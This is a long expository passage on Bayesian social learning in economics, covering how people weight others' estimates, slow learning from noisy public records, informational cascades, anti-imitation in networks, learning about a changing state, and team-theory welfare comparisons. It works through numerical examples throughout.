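Clara's best estimate is the average of all three signals, 103. Ben's announcement combines two signals, so it is twice as precise as her own signal, and she can reach 103 by giving it a weight of 2/3 and her own signal 1/3. Anna's announcement gets no weight because Ben's is a sufficient statistic for both Anna's signal and his own. This agrees with the rule for readings with shared errors, which gives the less precise reading no weight when the correlation between the errors equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.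 For Anna's and Ben's announcements, the correlation and the ratio are both 0.71.

Chamley (2020) shows in *Notes on Information and Coordination* that if everyone sees every announcement exactly, public precision after t people is τθ + tτε, the same as if they had published their signals. Person number t gives her own signal a weight of τε/(τθ + tτε). The hundredth person after Anna would give hers about 1%, so late estimates barely differ from one another. But no information is lost, because an observer who knows the weight can recover the signal. For example, Clara's announcement is 2 above Ben's 101. Multiplying this difference by 3 and adding it to 101 gives her signal, 107.

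Clara gets this right only if she realises that Ben listened to Anna. Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who treat every earlier action as if it reflected only the signal of the person who took it. If Clara did this, she would average 104, 101 and 107 and announce 104, giving Anna's signal a weight of 1/2 and Ben's 1/6. If everyone after her makes the same mistake, Anna's signal always keeps its weight of 1/2, and the crowd's estimate never becomes more accurate than the average of three or four independent signals. In Eyster and Rabin's own model, θ has only two possible values and people's actions reveal their beliefs exactly. A rational crowd always learns the truth there, but in simulations 11% of the naive crowds became certain of the wrong value.

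### A crowd seen through noise

To recover the hundredth person's signal, an observer has to multiply a tiny difference by about 100, which also multiplies any observation error. *How Fast Do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993) finds that this magnified error makes learning from market prices slow. In the model, firms choose their output without knowing a cost θ, such as a future pollution charge, and random shifts in demand make the price a noisy measure of other firms' information. *Learning from Others* (Vives, 1997) studies the same mechanism in a pure estimation problem, which is easier to follow.

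In each round, a new generation of very many people estimates θ. Each person has a private signal with precision τε and an independent error. Everyone then sees the generation's average estimate plus a random error u, drawn anew each round with precision τu. Later generations see all of these noisy averages. The error u has to affect the whole average, as a survey error does, because independent errors in individual estimates would cancel out.

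Let τₜ₋₁ be the precision of public information before round t, starting from τ₀ = τθ, and let mₜ₋₁ be the best estimate from that information. Each person weighs this estimate against her own signal in the usual way, so the weight on her signal is

aₜ = τε / (τε + τₜ₋₁)

The signal errors cancel out, so the average estimate is aₜθ + (1 − aₜ)mₜ₋₁. Everyone knows aₜ and mₜ₋₁. After subtracting the known part of the noisy average and dividing by aₜ, an observer has

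θ + uₜ/aₜ

which is a reading of θ with precision aₜ²τu. Its error is independent of the earlier ones, so the precisions add up:

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + aₜ²τu

If every precision equals 1 at the start, the two formulas give these values:

| Round | Weight on own signal | Precision added | Public precision afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 1.61 |
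| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 5.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 13.4 |

The reading θ + uₜ/aₜ has the same form as the one traders extract from the price in Hellwig's market, but there the response a does not fall as public information improves. If new traders with fresh signals arrived in that market every day, each day would add the same amount of precision. By contrast, traders who must order a fixed quantity before they know the price respond less and less as public information improves. *Rational Herds* (Chamley, 2004) therefore contrasts fast learning under limit orders with slow learning under market orders.

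### Why learning slows down but never stops

Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, calls this kind of learning self-correcting. The more precise public information is, the more people rely on it rather than on their own signals, so their actions reveal less about those signals and public precision rises more slowly.

More precise public information at the start can even leave the crowd less informed one round later. Suppose τε = 1 and τu = 16. If public precision starts at 1, people give their private signals a weight of 1/2, and the round adds 4, for a total of 5. If it starts at 2, the weight falls to 1/3 and the round adds about 1.8, for a total of about 3.8.

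Public precision grows without limit, so the public estimate converges to θ. If public precision were bounded, the weight on private signals would stay above some positive number, and each round would add at least a fixed amount of precision. The total would then eventually exceed the bound.

The speed follows from the same formulas. Once public precision τ is large, a is close to τε/τ, so a round adds about τε²τu/τ². A small increase in τ raises its cube by 3τ² times that increase, which here comes to 3τε²τu. The cube of public precision thus grows by the same amount in each round, and

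τₜ / t^(1/3) → (3τε²τu)^(1/3)

In the example, the constant on the right is 1.44, so the predicted precision after 1,000 rounds is 14.4, close to the actual 13.4. The amount of noise affects only this constant, not the cube-root growth. With one-eighth the noise variance, public precision would eventually be twice as high at each date. Halving the typical error of the public estimate requires four times the precision, which takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many without noise.

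Vives estimates that people need about 1,000 rounds with noise to learn what they would learn in about 10 without it. The comparison requires that one person acts per round, or that everyone in a round makes the same error, since otherwise the first noise-free average would reveal θ exactly. It is also based only on growth rates (10 is the cube root of 1,000), without the constant factor. With one person per round and every precision equal to 1, ten noise-free rounds raise public precision to 11. Reaching 11 with noise takes about 580 rounds, and matching 100 noise-free rounds takes about 350,000.

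Precision grows with the cube root of time only if nobody is perfectly informed. If 5% of each generation knew θ exactly, they would ignore the public record, so the average weight on private information could never fall below 0.05. Each round would then add at least 0.0025τu to public precision, which would grow in proportion to time.

### Signals that cost money, and averages that mix old and new

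Learning is slower still when people have to pay for their signals. In work with Roberto Burguet that Vives summarises, each person chooses how much precision to buy to minimise the variance of her estimate plus the cost. If each unit of precision costs 0.01, she buys enough to bring her total precision, public and private, to 10. With τu = 1, public precision rises slowly towards 10 but never passes it. Every generation is equally well informed, and the public record only lets later generations spend less on signals.

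The crowd learns θ completely only if the marginal cost of precision approaches zero as the amount bought approaches zero. A cost proportional to the square of precision meets this condition, but public precision then grows only as the seventh root of time. Vives sees this case as a way out of Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox. Public information reveals θ fully only in the limit, so people at every date still have a reason to buy a little information of their own.

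In Vives's model, people can tell the rounds apart. In Larson's *Inertia in Social Learning from a Summary Statistic* (2011), there is no noise, but people see only an average of past actions. A student deciding how long to stay in school may know the average education of working adults, but not who made their choice when. An early signal affects this average through the action of the person who received it, and again through everyone whose choice it influenced. Someone who sees only the average cannot correct for this repetition, even if she knows about it.

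If old actions never leave the average, precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The crowd needs roughly eⁿ rounds to learn as much as it would from n published signals, or about 22,000 rounds for ten signals. In one of Larson's examples, the errors of the first generation account for at least 82% of the error of every later one. Learning regains its full speed if old actions drop out of the average fast enough, at an exponential rate. It also does if each person sees only her immediate predecessor, for the same reason that Clara needed only Ben's announcement.

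### Choices between two options

These crowds keep learning because people can adjust their actions by any amount, however small. Learning can stop when people have to pick one of two options, as in an example Abhijit Banerjee described in 1992. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everybody starts out 51% sure that A is better, and each person has a private signal of equal quality. Suppose that 99 of the signals favour B, but the first person in line has the one that favours A. She chooses A. The second person infers her signal, which cancels out his own, so he follows the prior and also chooses A. He would have chosen A whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. All hundred people choose A, although their signals together make it almost certain that B is better.

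Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who published a similar model in the same year, called this an informational cascade. Everyone rationally ignores her own signal, so actions reveal nothing and learning stops. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be better at first, and each signal is right with probability 2/3. Eyster and Rabin explain that a cascade starts as soon as one option is two choices ahead. The lead implies two more signals for that option than against it, and a single contrary signal cannot outweigh them. On average, 3.6 people act on their own signals before a cascade starts, and the crowd settles on the worse option one time in five.

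People in this cascade are 80% confident that they have chosen correctly, and 80% of such cascades are correct. Eyster and Rabin point out that rational crowds can therefore be wrong often or very confident, but not both. The naive people in their model, who count each new follower as another independent signal, become certain even when they are wrong.

Cascades require both a choice between a few options and signals of limited strength, so that no signal can overturn a firm public belief. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that if signals can be arbitrarily strong, everybody eventually makes the right choice. Normal signals can be arbitrarily strong, because a sufficiently extreme reading outweighs any public belief. A crowd with normal signals still ends up in a herd, in which everyone happens to do the same thing, but it never enters a cascade. Every choice remains slightly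 informative, because the person making it could have received a signal strong enough to make her dissent.

### How fast a crowd learns from yes-or-no choices

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, measured the speed for normal signals. The hidden state is either +1 or −1, each with probability 1/2, and each signal is the state plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. People choose in turn which value they think is right, and everyone sees all earlier choices. The researchers track the logarithm of the odds that an outside observer gives to the true state. If people could see one another's signals, these log odds would grow in proportion to the number of people, t. When they see only choices, the log odds eventually behave like

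(2√2/σ) × √(log t)

The log odds double only when the crowd grows to the fourth power of its size, for instance from a hundred people to a hundred million.

Public confidence grows slowly because agreement becomes uninformative. When the public is almost sure that the state is +1, a person who also chooses +1 reveals only that she didn't get a rare, very low signal. Her choice raises the public's log odds on +1 by roughly the probability of such a signal if the state were −1. With normal signals, that probability falls about as fast as the bell curve's tail as confidence grows, so each gain in confidence makes the next agreeing choice much less informative. The crowd is certain to stop making mistakes eventually, but the expected time until it does is infinite.

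Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, proposed a stricter standard than eventual success and found when a crowd meets it. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) states the standard as a finite expected number of wrong choices. Let F(q) be the probability that someone's private signal alone leaves her with a belief of q or less in one of the two states. Learning is efficient by this standard exactly when the integral of 1/F(q) from 0 to 1 is finite, which requires strong signals to be fairly common.

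If F(q) shrinks like q^α as q approaches zero, learning is efficient when α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. When α is 1/2, roughly one signal in 100 leaves someone with a belief of 1/10,000 or less. When all private beliefs are equally likely, α is 1, only one signal in 10,000 does so, and learning is barely inefficient. For normal signals, F(q) shrinks faster than any power of q, so learning is inefficient there too. Rosenberg and Vieille also found that efficiency does not depend on whether people see all earlier choices or only the latest one.

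Brandl and colleagues ask whether a planner could speed up learning by choosing what to tell people about earlier choices. They show that no such policy makes learning efficient if α is 1 or more. Precise information keeps a person from making a mistake but also makes her ignore her own signal, so the planner learns little from her choice. Vague information has the opposite effects.

The planner could also pay people to go against the crowd. Learning then becomes efficient only if he offers infinitely many people subsidies almost as large as the gain from choosing correctly. His expected spending can still be arbitrarily small, because few people have signals strong enough to make them accept. These theorems cover signals whose tails follow a power law, so they do not apply directly to normal signals.

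Brandl and colleagues discuss crowds in which everyone believes that the others' signals are somewhat less informative than they really are. Such people trust their own signals more and overturn wrong herds sooner, which makes learning efficient for any α. Disclosure cannot achieve this. According to *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), people who make the opposite mistake and give their predecessors' actions too much weight form permanent wrong herds with positive probability.

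Smith and Sørensen's result for strong signals applies to two possible states. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three states, normal signals no longer guarantee that the crowd gets it right. In one example, an asset is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued (states 1, 2 and 3), and each investor sees the state plus a normal error with variance 1. Buying gains 1 in state 1, where investors expect a rebound, and in state 3, where they expect a bubble they can ride. Buying loses 1 in state 2, and not buying yields zero.

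An extreme signal can make an investor nearly certain of state 1 or of state 3, but no signal can make her nearly certain of state 2. Even a signal of exactly 2 is only 1.65 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1 or state 3. If the three states are equally likely at first, that signal raises the probability of state 2 to only 45%. All investors buy regardless of their signals, and in one case out of three they are all wrong.

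Chen finds that a third option, selling a small amount, restores learning for every prior if it pays best in state 3 and worst in states 1 and 2. An investor with a very high signal then sells instead of buying, so the others can learn something about her signal from her choice.

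## Learning from particular people: weights in a network

Most of the crowds in the previous section shared one public record. In daily life people learn from particular others, such as colleagues, neighbours or a few newspapers, and those sources have often learned from one another. The right weight on each source then depends on who has learned from whom.

### Overlapping sources and negative weights

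Anna, Ben and Clara again estimate θ with no prior information and equally precise signals, but this time Ben and Clara each hear only Anna's announcement. Anna's signal is 104, and she announces it. Ben's is 98, so he announces 101, the average of his signal and hers. Clara's is 107, so she announces 105.5. Dana has a signal of 99 and hears all three announcements.

Dana would like to average the four signals. Twice Ben's announcement is the sum of his signal and Anna's, and twice Clara's is the sum of hers and Anna's. Adding the two counts Anna's signal twice, so Dana subtracts it once. If a, b and c are the three announcements and s₄ is her own signal, her best estimate is

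(2b + 2c − a + s₄)/4

which is 102. The weights are 1/2 each on Ben and Clara, 1/4 on her own signal and −1/4 on Anna.

Suppose Anna had announced 108 instead, while Ben and Clara announced the same numbers as before. Ben and Clara each averaged their own signal with Anna's number, so their signals must each have been 4 lower. The four signals would then add up to 4 less, and Dana's estimate would fall by 1 even though Anna's signal was higher.

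The rule for readings with shared errors gives the same weights. If Dana heard only Anna and Ben, she would give Anna a weight of zero. Clara's announcement also overlaps with Anna's, which pushes the weight below zero. If Dana gave the four numbers equal weight, Anna's signal would make up half of her estimate, and the estimate's error variance would be 0.34 instead of 0.25 (taking each signal's variance as 1).

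Economists call this behaviour anti-imitation. In 2014, Eyster and Rabin gave general conditions under which rational people who act in sequence will anti-imitate some of their predecessors.

### When the common source is out of sight

Dana can subtract Anna's signal only if she hears it. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, study the case where she hears only Ben and Clara. They assume that the state has two possible values, which makes the best rule linear in the log odds, but this example comes out the same for a normal state. Dana's best estimate is now (4b + 4c + 3s₄)/11, or 102.09. It is as precise as 11/3 independent signals instead of 4, because any weights on b and c that count Ben's and Clara's signals correctly count Anna's too heavily.

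The loss is small here, but it grows with the number of people who have heard Anna. Suppose Dana hears 100 people, each of whom has averaged a private signal with Anna's. Their private errors nearly cancel in the average, but half of Anna's error remains. However many such people she hears, Dana never learns more than she would from four independent signals. If she also hears Anna, she can recover all 101 signals, and her weight on Anna is −99/102, or about −0.97.

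Now put people into generations of K, and let each person see the estimates of everyone in the previous generation but nobody earlier. Measure precision in units of one private signal, and let M be the precision of what a generation learns from its predecessors. Everyone in that generation combines the same inherited estimate, with weight M/(M + 1), with her own signal. The average of their new estimates has an error variance of (M + 1/K)/(M + 1)², so the next generation learns

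M′ = (M + 1)²/(M + 1/K)

With K = 100, the second generation learns as much as it would from 100 signals. The third learns as much as it would from about 102, although 200 people have received signals by then. Once M is large, each generation receives 100 signals but adds only as much information as 2 − 1/K, or 1.99, signals would provide.

Dasaratha and He prove that the gain stays below two signals per generation in a wider class of networks, where each person sees the same number of predecessors and every pair in a generation shares the same number of sources. Seeing further back helps a little, but even people who see every estimate from the last ten or fifty generations gain fewer than four signals per generation. The extra observations help one generation separate the information in its sources' estimates, but they leave the next generation with more to separate. It is an open question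 whether less regular networks could let everyone gain more than two signals from the previous generation alone.

Society loses almost no information if each newcomer also learns the private signal of one member of the previous generation, for instance from a mentor. She can then work out the inherited estimate and subtract it from everybody else's estimates. Separating people can also help an observer who sees them all. If 100 workers per generation learn only within pairs, each worker gains 1.5 signals' worth of information per generation, but an executive who sees every pair gains 75 signals' worth, because the pairs' errors are independent.

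Dasaratha and He also computed how much rational people would learn on the Facebook friendship networks of 100 American colleges, using assumed signals and an assumed order in which students act. The share of all signals that reached people's estimates ranged from 26% to 75%, and much of the variation came from how tightly friends clustered. All these results assume that everyone knows the whole network, which is more than real students would know.

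### When the group keeps talking

People in these networks speak once, but in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz, 2010) they speak repeatedly about a state that does not change. Each person receives one signal at the start. In every round she tells her neighbours her current estimate, hears theirs, and recomputes her best estimate from everything she has heard so far. Every estimate is a weighted sum of the original signals, so she can calculate her weights from a covariance matrix. This requires knowing the network but not the value of anyone's signal.

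Take a line in which Anna talks only to Ben, Ben to Anna and Clara, Clara to Ben and Dana, and Dana only to Clara. With the same four signals, their estimates develop like this:

| Round | Anna | Ben | Clara | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 104 | 98 | 107 | 99 |
| 1 | 101 | 103 | 101.33 | 103 |
| 2 | 103 | 102 | 102 | 101.33 |
| 3 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |

In the second round, Ben hears 101 from Anna, an average of two signals, and 101.33 from Clara, an average of three. Both averages include his own signal, 98, so he subtracts it once: (2 × 101 + 3 × 101.33 − 98)/4 = 102. Here the negative weight falls on his own earlier announcement. Anna, at the end of the line, hears only from Ben, so she copies his last estimate.

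After three rounds, everyone holds the average of all four signals. No group can pool its signals in fewer rounds than the diameter of its network, the largest number of steps between any two people, which is three here. Mossel and colleagues prove that every network without loops reaches the average in that minimum time. In any connected network, the process ends within 2ND rounds, where N is the number of people and D the diameter. A person's estimate can change at most N times, because each change requires an announcement she could not have worked out from earlier ones. If one person's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, everybody has already settled on it.

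Each person always gives her own signal a weight of at least 1/N, because the others cannot supply more than N − 1 signals' worth of information. They all end up with the same estimate, so that estimate gives every signal a weight of at least 1/N. The weights add up to one, so each is exactly 1/N and the shared estimate is the plain average.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel proved in 2003 that rational people in such a network end up pooling all their information. Mossel and colleagues later bounded how long this takes and showed that the calculations are feasible. They also found that on networks without loops, most pairs of people learn very little about each other's individual signals, even though everyone ends up knowing the average.

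### Averaging with fixed weights

DeMarzo and colleagues doubted that people do such calculations. In the boundedly rational part of their paper, *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, people weigh their neighbours correctly in the first round, when the announcements are raw signals. They keep using the same weights in later rounds, as if every announcement were new evidence. This is a case of a rule Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which everyone repeatedly takes a weighted average of her neighbours' latest estimates, with fixed weights.

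In the line of four people, each person averages her own number with those of the people she hears, and the group converges on 102.1, which is nearly right. If signals are equally precise, a person's weight in the consensus is proportional to the number of people she listens to, counting herself. Ben and Clara therefore get 30% each, and the two people at the ends get 20% each.

The error can be much larger when one person is at the centre. Suppose one person talks to 100 others who talk only to her. Rational people would pool all 101 signals in two rounds. With fixed weights, the central person's signal gets 34% of the weight, because it comes back to her from everyone she talks to and she counts it again each time. The consensus is only as precise as about 8.5 signals. In a circle, everybody has two neighbours and so the same influence, and fixed weights lead to the exact average. Fixed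 weights can therefore work well when the state doesn't change and nobody is too prominent.

### Weights for a state that keeps changing

A student looking for a job wants to know what the labour market is like now, and last year's graduates can tell her only what it was like then. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from neighbours about a changing state*, give the hidden state a new value each period:

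θₜ = δθₜ₋₁ + νₜ

The change νₜ is normal with variance 1, and δ, which is at most 1 in absolute value, measures how persistent the state is. Each position in the network, such as a role in a firm, has a new occupant every period. She sees the previous period's estimates from neighbouring positions and a new private signal with error variance σᵢ², then announces her best estimate of the current state. The model also allows people to see several past periods. Frongillo and colleagues had solved the case where everyone sees everyone, but here each person may see only a few others.

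The equilibrium weights come from a loop with four steps:

1. Start with a table V of the covariances between people's errors in the last period, where Vⱼₖ is the covariance between the errors of persons j and k.
2. Treat each neighbour's last estimate, multiplied by δ, as a reading of today's state. Its error is δ times her old error, minus the change νₜ, which she could not have known. So the errors of two such readings have covariance δ²Vⱼₖ + 1. The error in a fresh private signal is independent of them.
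3. Each person applies the rule for readings with shared errors. This gives her a weight wᵢ for her own signal and a weight Wᵢⱼ for each neighbour j. The weights depend on V but not on what anyone announced, so she could work them out in advance.
4. These weights determine the new errors. The covariance between persons i and j is now the sum of WᵢₖWⱼₗ(δ²Vₖₗ + 1) over everyone k that i sees and everyone l that j sees. For a person's own variance, add wᵢ²σᵢ².

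The steps turn one covariance table into the next, a map that Dasaratha and colleagues call Φ. A stationary equilibrium is a table that Φ leaves unchanged, so people use the same weights in every period. Those weights are the best response to the errors that result from using them.

In a very large network where everyone sees everyone, with δ = 1 and all signal variances equal to 1, the table reduces to one number, the covariance v between two people's errors. Each pass through the loop turns v into (v + 1)/(v + 2)². If the errors start out independent, v goes from 0 to 0.25 and then settles at 0.247. Each person gives her own signal a weight of 0.555, compared with 0.618 for someone working alone and 0.586 in Frongillo and colleagues' group of two. If she knew the previous state exactly, the weight would be 0.5.

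Dasaratha and colleagues prove that at least one stationary equilibrium always exists. Each person's estimate is at least as accurate as her own signal and at most as accurate as it would be if she knew the previous state exactly, so the possible tables form a bounded set. This set is also closed and convex, and any continuous map from such a set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

It is not known in general whether there is only one equilibrium. The researchers prove uniqueness for some symmetric networks, including those where everyone sees everyone. In other networks, Φ need not bring two different tables closer together at each step, so the usual proof fails. In all their numerical examples, though, applying Φ repeatedly led to the same table from every starting point.

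In the model, a person needs to know only how her own neighbours' errors vary together. She could estimate this from past records of their estimates and the true state, using something like a regression.

### Why a reader needs two kinds of newspaper

A drifting state changes which sources are worth having. In an example by Dasaratha and colleagues, many media outlets learn the previous state exactly from a common source, and each receives its own noisy signal of the current one. A reader with no signal of her own sees the outlets' reports a period later, so at best she can learn what the state was one period earlier.

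Suppose the state was 100 and has moved to 103. Type A outlets have signals with an error variance of 0.25, so their best reports put a weight of 0.8 on the signal and 0.2 on the old state. Their signal errors cancel out across many outlets, so the average type A report is 0.8 × 103 + 0.2 × 100 = 102.4. Type B outlets have signals with an error variance of 1, so they weigh the signal and the old state equally, and their average report is 101.5.

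If all the outlets are of type A, the reader sees an average of 102.4 and has no better estimate, because that average could come from a state that moved from 100 to 103 or from one that stayed at 102.4. Following more outlets averages out more of the signal errors, but every report still puts the same 20% weight on old news.

With both types she has two equations for two unknowns. The combination

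(5/3)A − (2/3)B

contains 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 of the latest state and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 of the old one. It gives 170.67 − 67.67 = 103. The reader uses the slower outlets to measure how much old news is in the faster ones, and subtracts it.

She gains from having type B outlets even though they are worse informed. With 100 outlets of type A, her estimate of the latest state has an error variance of about 0.042, nearly all of it from old news. Replacing 50 of them with type B outlets lowers the variance to 0.011, by the formula above. The remaining variance comes from signal error and shrinks further as she adds outlets.

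A naive reader who mistook each report for the outlet's raw signal would weight the reports in proportion to their precisions, 0.8 for type A and 0.2 for type B, and estimate 102.22. That is further from the truth than type A's reports alone. No positive weights that add up to one can raise her estimate above 102.4.

### How far diverse signals help

The same logic applies in large networks where everybody learns from others. Dasaratha and colleagues measure how well a person learns by the variance of her error when she estimates the previous state from her neighbours alone. Even with the best possible behaviour, this variance can't shrink faster than 1/d, where d is the number of people she sees.

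Their main theorem concerns random networks in which the chance that one person sees another depends on the groups they belong to. The networks satisfy signal diversity if everyone can expect to see members of at least one group that contains two different signal precisions. As the number of people n grows, it becomes almost certain that the network has an equilibrium in which everyone's error variance is below C/n for some constant C. This is the best possible rate, since people in these networks see a fixed share of the population. The theorem does not exclude other, worse equilibria. But if the process has a first period, in which people have only their own signals, there is just one equilibrium, and it stays close to the low-error one.

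If all signals are equally precise, the result fails. In networks where everyone sees everyone, neighbours then mix old and new information in the same proportions, so the best weights on them are equal and nobody can subtract the old part. The error therefore never vanishes, however large the network is. Differences in people's positions in the network are a poor substitute for differences in signal precision. When precisions are identical, no network makes almost everyone's error shrink as fast as diverse signals allow.

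The loss of accuracy is greatest when the state is persistent and signals are poor, because people then rely mostly on old estimates that rely on still older ones. With δ = 1 and a signal variance of 100, everyone's estimate of the current state has an error variance of about 6.9 in a very large network where everyone sees everyone. If half the people instead had a signal variance of 200, the error variance would drop to about 1, but this would take roughly ten thousand people because the two halves' estimates are so similar that separating them amplifies the signal errors.

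A single person who differs from the rest can serve the same purpose. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State Online Appendix* gives a case in which one person's signal becomes useless and everyone benefits, including her. She can only repeat what the group already believed, so the others learn from her exactly what to subtract, as Dana did from Anna.

This success requires anti-imitation. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that if nobody uses negative weights, and everyone gives others' estimates at least some minimum total weight, no one's error vanishes, even in an arbitrarily large network with diverse signals. Averaging with fixed, non-negative weights can work well when the state is constant, but it therefore always leaves some old news in the estimate when the state moves. Their equilibrium, like DeGroot's rule, puts constant weights on neighbours' last estimates, but the weights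 come from the covariances and some are negative.

### Who has influence

Dasaratha and colleagues define a person's social influence as the total weight that all later estimates give to her private signal. They note that in the fixed-weight model of DeMarzo and colleagues, a person's influence over the final consensus is proportional to the precision of her signal and to the number of her contacts. When the state changes over time and people choose their weights in equilibrium, the number of contacts matters about as much as before, but precision matters far more.

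In simulated networks of 40 people with five contacts each and δ = 0.9, half the people had a signal variance of 1 and the other half 2. The better informed half had signals that were twice as precise, but they had about 6.3 times as much influence. When the variances were 1 and 4, the less informed half had negative influence, so a high signal for one of them lowered other people's later estimates overall.

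A more precise signal improves a person's estimate and leads her to give more weight to new information that nobody else has. Additional contacts also improve her estimate, but they lead her to rely more on older information that her neighbours may already have from someone else.

### The same weights on village networks

The theorem describes networks that grow without limit, so Dasaratha and colleagues also computed equilibria on real ones, using data on social ties in 43 Indian villages. The villages averaged 212 people, with 19 contacts per person. When every villager had a signal variance of 2 and δ was 0.9, the average error variance in estimating the previous state was 0.555. When half the villagers had a signal variance of 3 and the other half 1.5, which keeps the average precision the same, the error variance fell to 0.470.

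That drop is 6.5 times the standard deviation across villages with identical signals, and larger than the drop the most favourable village network achieved without diversity. Small differences in signal quality hardly helped. The worse variance had to rise by 50% before the error moved about halfway towards its value under extreme diversity.

Only the networks in this exercise come from the villages. The researchers had no data on what villagers know or how they weigh one another's opinions, so the numbers are calculations of what rational people with these contacts would achieve.

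## Whether equilibrium weights serve the group

In both the village and market examples, each person's weights are best given the weights that everyone else uses. The group might still do better if all its members changed their weights together. A benchmark for judging this should not let people pool their signals directly, because they cannot do that in these models.

### A team with one goal

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed such a benchmark, first in articles (Radner's main one appeared in 1962) and then in a 1972 book on the economic theory of teams. Members of an organisation control different actions, know different things and want different things. As Ui (2008) explains in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, Marschak and Radner kept the first two differences but gave every member the same goal. Each member still has to act on her own information. Before any signals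 arrive, the team agrees on a rule that tells each member what to do for every signal she might see.

Radner proved that if the goal is a quadratic function of the actions with a single peak, and the signals and the state are jointly normal, then exactly one set of rules is best, and every rule in it is linear. He also showed that if no member can improve the result by changing her rule alone, the team cannot improve it by changing their rules together. Matching coefficients therefore gives the team's weights, as it does in an equilibrium.

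A team's best weights need not give each member her most accurate estimate. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, recount an example of Radner's in which two members choose actions x₁ and x₂ and want to minimise

(x₁ − θ)² + (x₂ − θ)² + 2q(x₁ − θ)(x₂ − θ)

With q above zero, it is especially costly for both to err in the same direction. Suppose that each sees a private signal and that both see a public signal y with precision τy. If they put a weight of w on their private signals, the expected loss is 2w²/τε + 2(1 + q)(1 − w)²/τy, because the error in the public signal is the only one they share. The best weight is

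w = (1 + q)τε / [τy + (1 + q)τε]

With equal precisions and q = 0.5, this is 0.6, although 0.5 would give each of them the better estimate.

Some equilibria meet the team standard. In the market where small firms choose their output before they know the price, a firm's equilibrium weight on its signal was 0.286. According to *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms*, a large market of this kind maximises expected total surplus (the value to buyers minus the cost of production) among all rules that use only each firm's own signal. The market would do better if the firms could pool their signals, and they would then respond to the strength of demand with a weight of 1/3. The price equals the value of one more unit to buyers, and no firm learns anything from another's output.

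### Actions that inform others

People do learn from one another's actions in the crowd where each generation sees a noisy average of earlier estimates. A person who puts more weight on her own signal makes that average more informative for later generations, but she doesn't benefit from this herself. This benefit to others is the information externality. Vives measures the loss it causes by comparing the crowd with a team that wants to keep the errors of all generations small. He considers only linear rules for the team. Radner's theorem does not cover teams in which one member's action changes what another sees, and Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that a nonlinear rule can do better in such teams.

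Take two generations, with τθ = τε = 1 and noise in the public average of precision τu = 4. If the first generation puts a weight of a on its private signals, the error variances of the two generations are

(1 − a)²/τθ + a²/τε and 1/(τθ + a²τu + τε)

Left to themselves, people in the first generation choose a = 0.5, and the error variance is 0.5 for them and 0.333 for the second generation. The team would choose a = 0.6, which raises the first variance to 0.52 and lowers the second to 0.291. Because 0.5 minimizes the first generation's error, a slightly larger weight barely raises that error but lowers the second generation's by much more.

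The same bias appears within a single round if people can respond to the current noisy average, as traders do to the price. With these precisions, the equilibrium weight on the private signal is 0.39, below the team's 0.46.

The team starts with higher private weights than the crowd. In later generations its weights are often lower, because it has built up a better public record. Its public precision still grows only with the cube root of time. To learn faster, the team would have to keep the weight on private signals above some fixed level forever, which would do more harm than good once the public estimate was accurate. The crowd's slow learning is therefore not in itself a sign of waste. The crowd's loss comes from accumulating too little public precision, and in one of Vives's examples the relative loss is around 25%. When people have to pay for their signals, it reaches 35% in some of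 his simulations, because people who lean too much on the public record also buy too little information.

### Why a public announcement can slow learning

Giving people more public information may not help if they rely on it too much. Manuel Amador and Pierre-Olivier Weill studied this question in a 2007 paper that Vives summarises. In their continuous-time model, each person learns from others through a noisy public record of the average action and a private sample of what people are doing, which has its own error. The precision of private information also grows over time, and both sources are more informative when people respond more strongly to what they privately know.

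Suppose the prior and each person's first signal both have precision 1, and the noise in each channel has precision 1 per unit of time. The weight on private information starts at 1/2. Each channel then adds 1/4 to total precision per unit of time, the weight stays at 1/2, and total precision reaches 52 after 100 units of time.

If an agency publishes a report at the start that raises the precision of the prior from 1 to 2, the weight on private information drops to 1/3, and each channel at first adds only 1/9. Until about time 4, people are better informed than they would have been without the report. After that they are worse informed, because the report adds precision only once but slows both channels for a long time. At time 100, their total precision is 46.3.

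Amador and Weill found that a small release of this kind does harm if people wait long enough before θ is revealed and their errors are settled, while a large enough release always helps. The harm depends on the private channel, because without it a better prior in the continuous-time model leaves public precision higher at every later date.

A planner who cannot see anyone's signal can still get people to put more weight on their private signals by rewarding them for acting differently from the average. In the example with two generations, suppose each person in the first generation loses (x − θ)² as before but receives a bonus of one third of her squared distance from the average action. She can expect to be far from the average only if she relies on something others don't know. When everyone faces the same bonus, her best weight on her signal is 0.6, which is also the best weight for the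 team.

### The wish to match others

Many situations push the other way and reward people for being close to everyone else, as in Keynes's newspaper contest. Morris and Shin put this into a linear-Gaussian model with a very large number of people. Person i chooses an action xᵢ and gets

−(1 − r)(xᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between her action and other people's, L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over everyone, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching. Because L̄ is subtracted, other people's losses offset one person's gain from matching, so the group's welfare depends only on how close people's actions are to θ.

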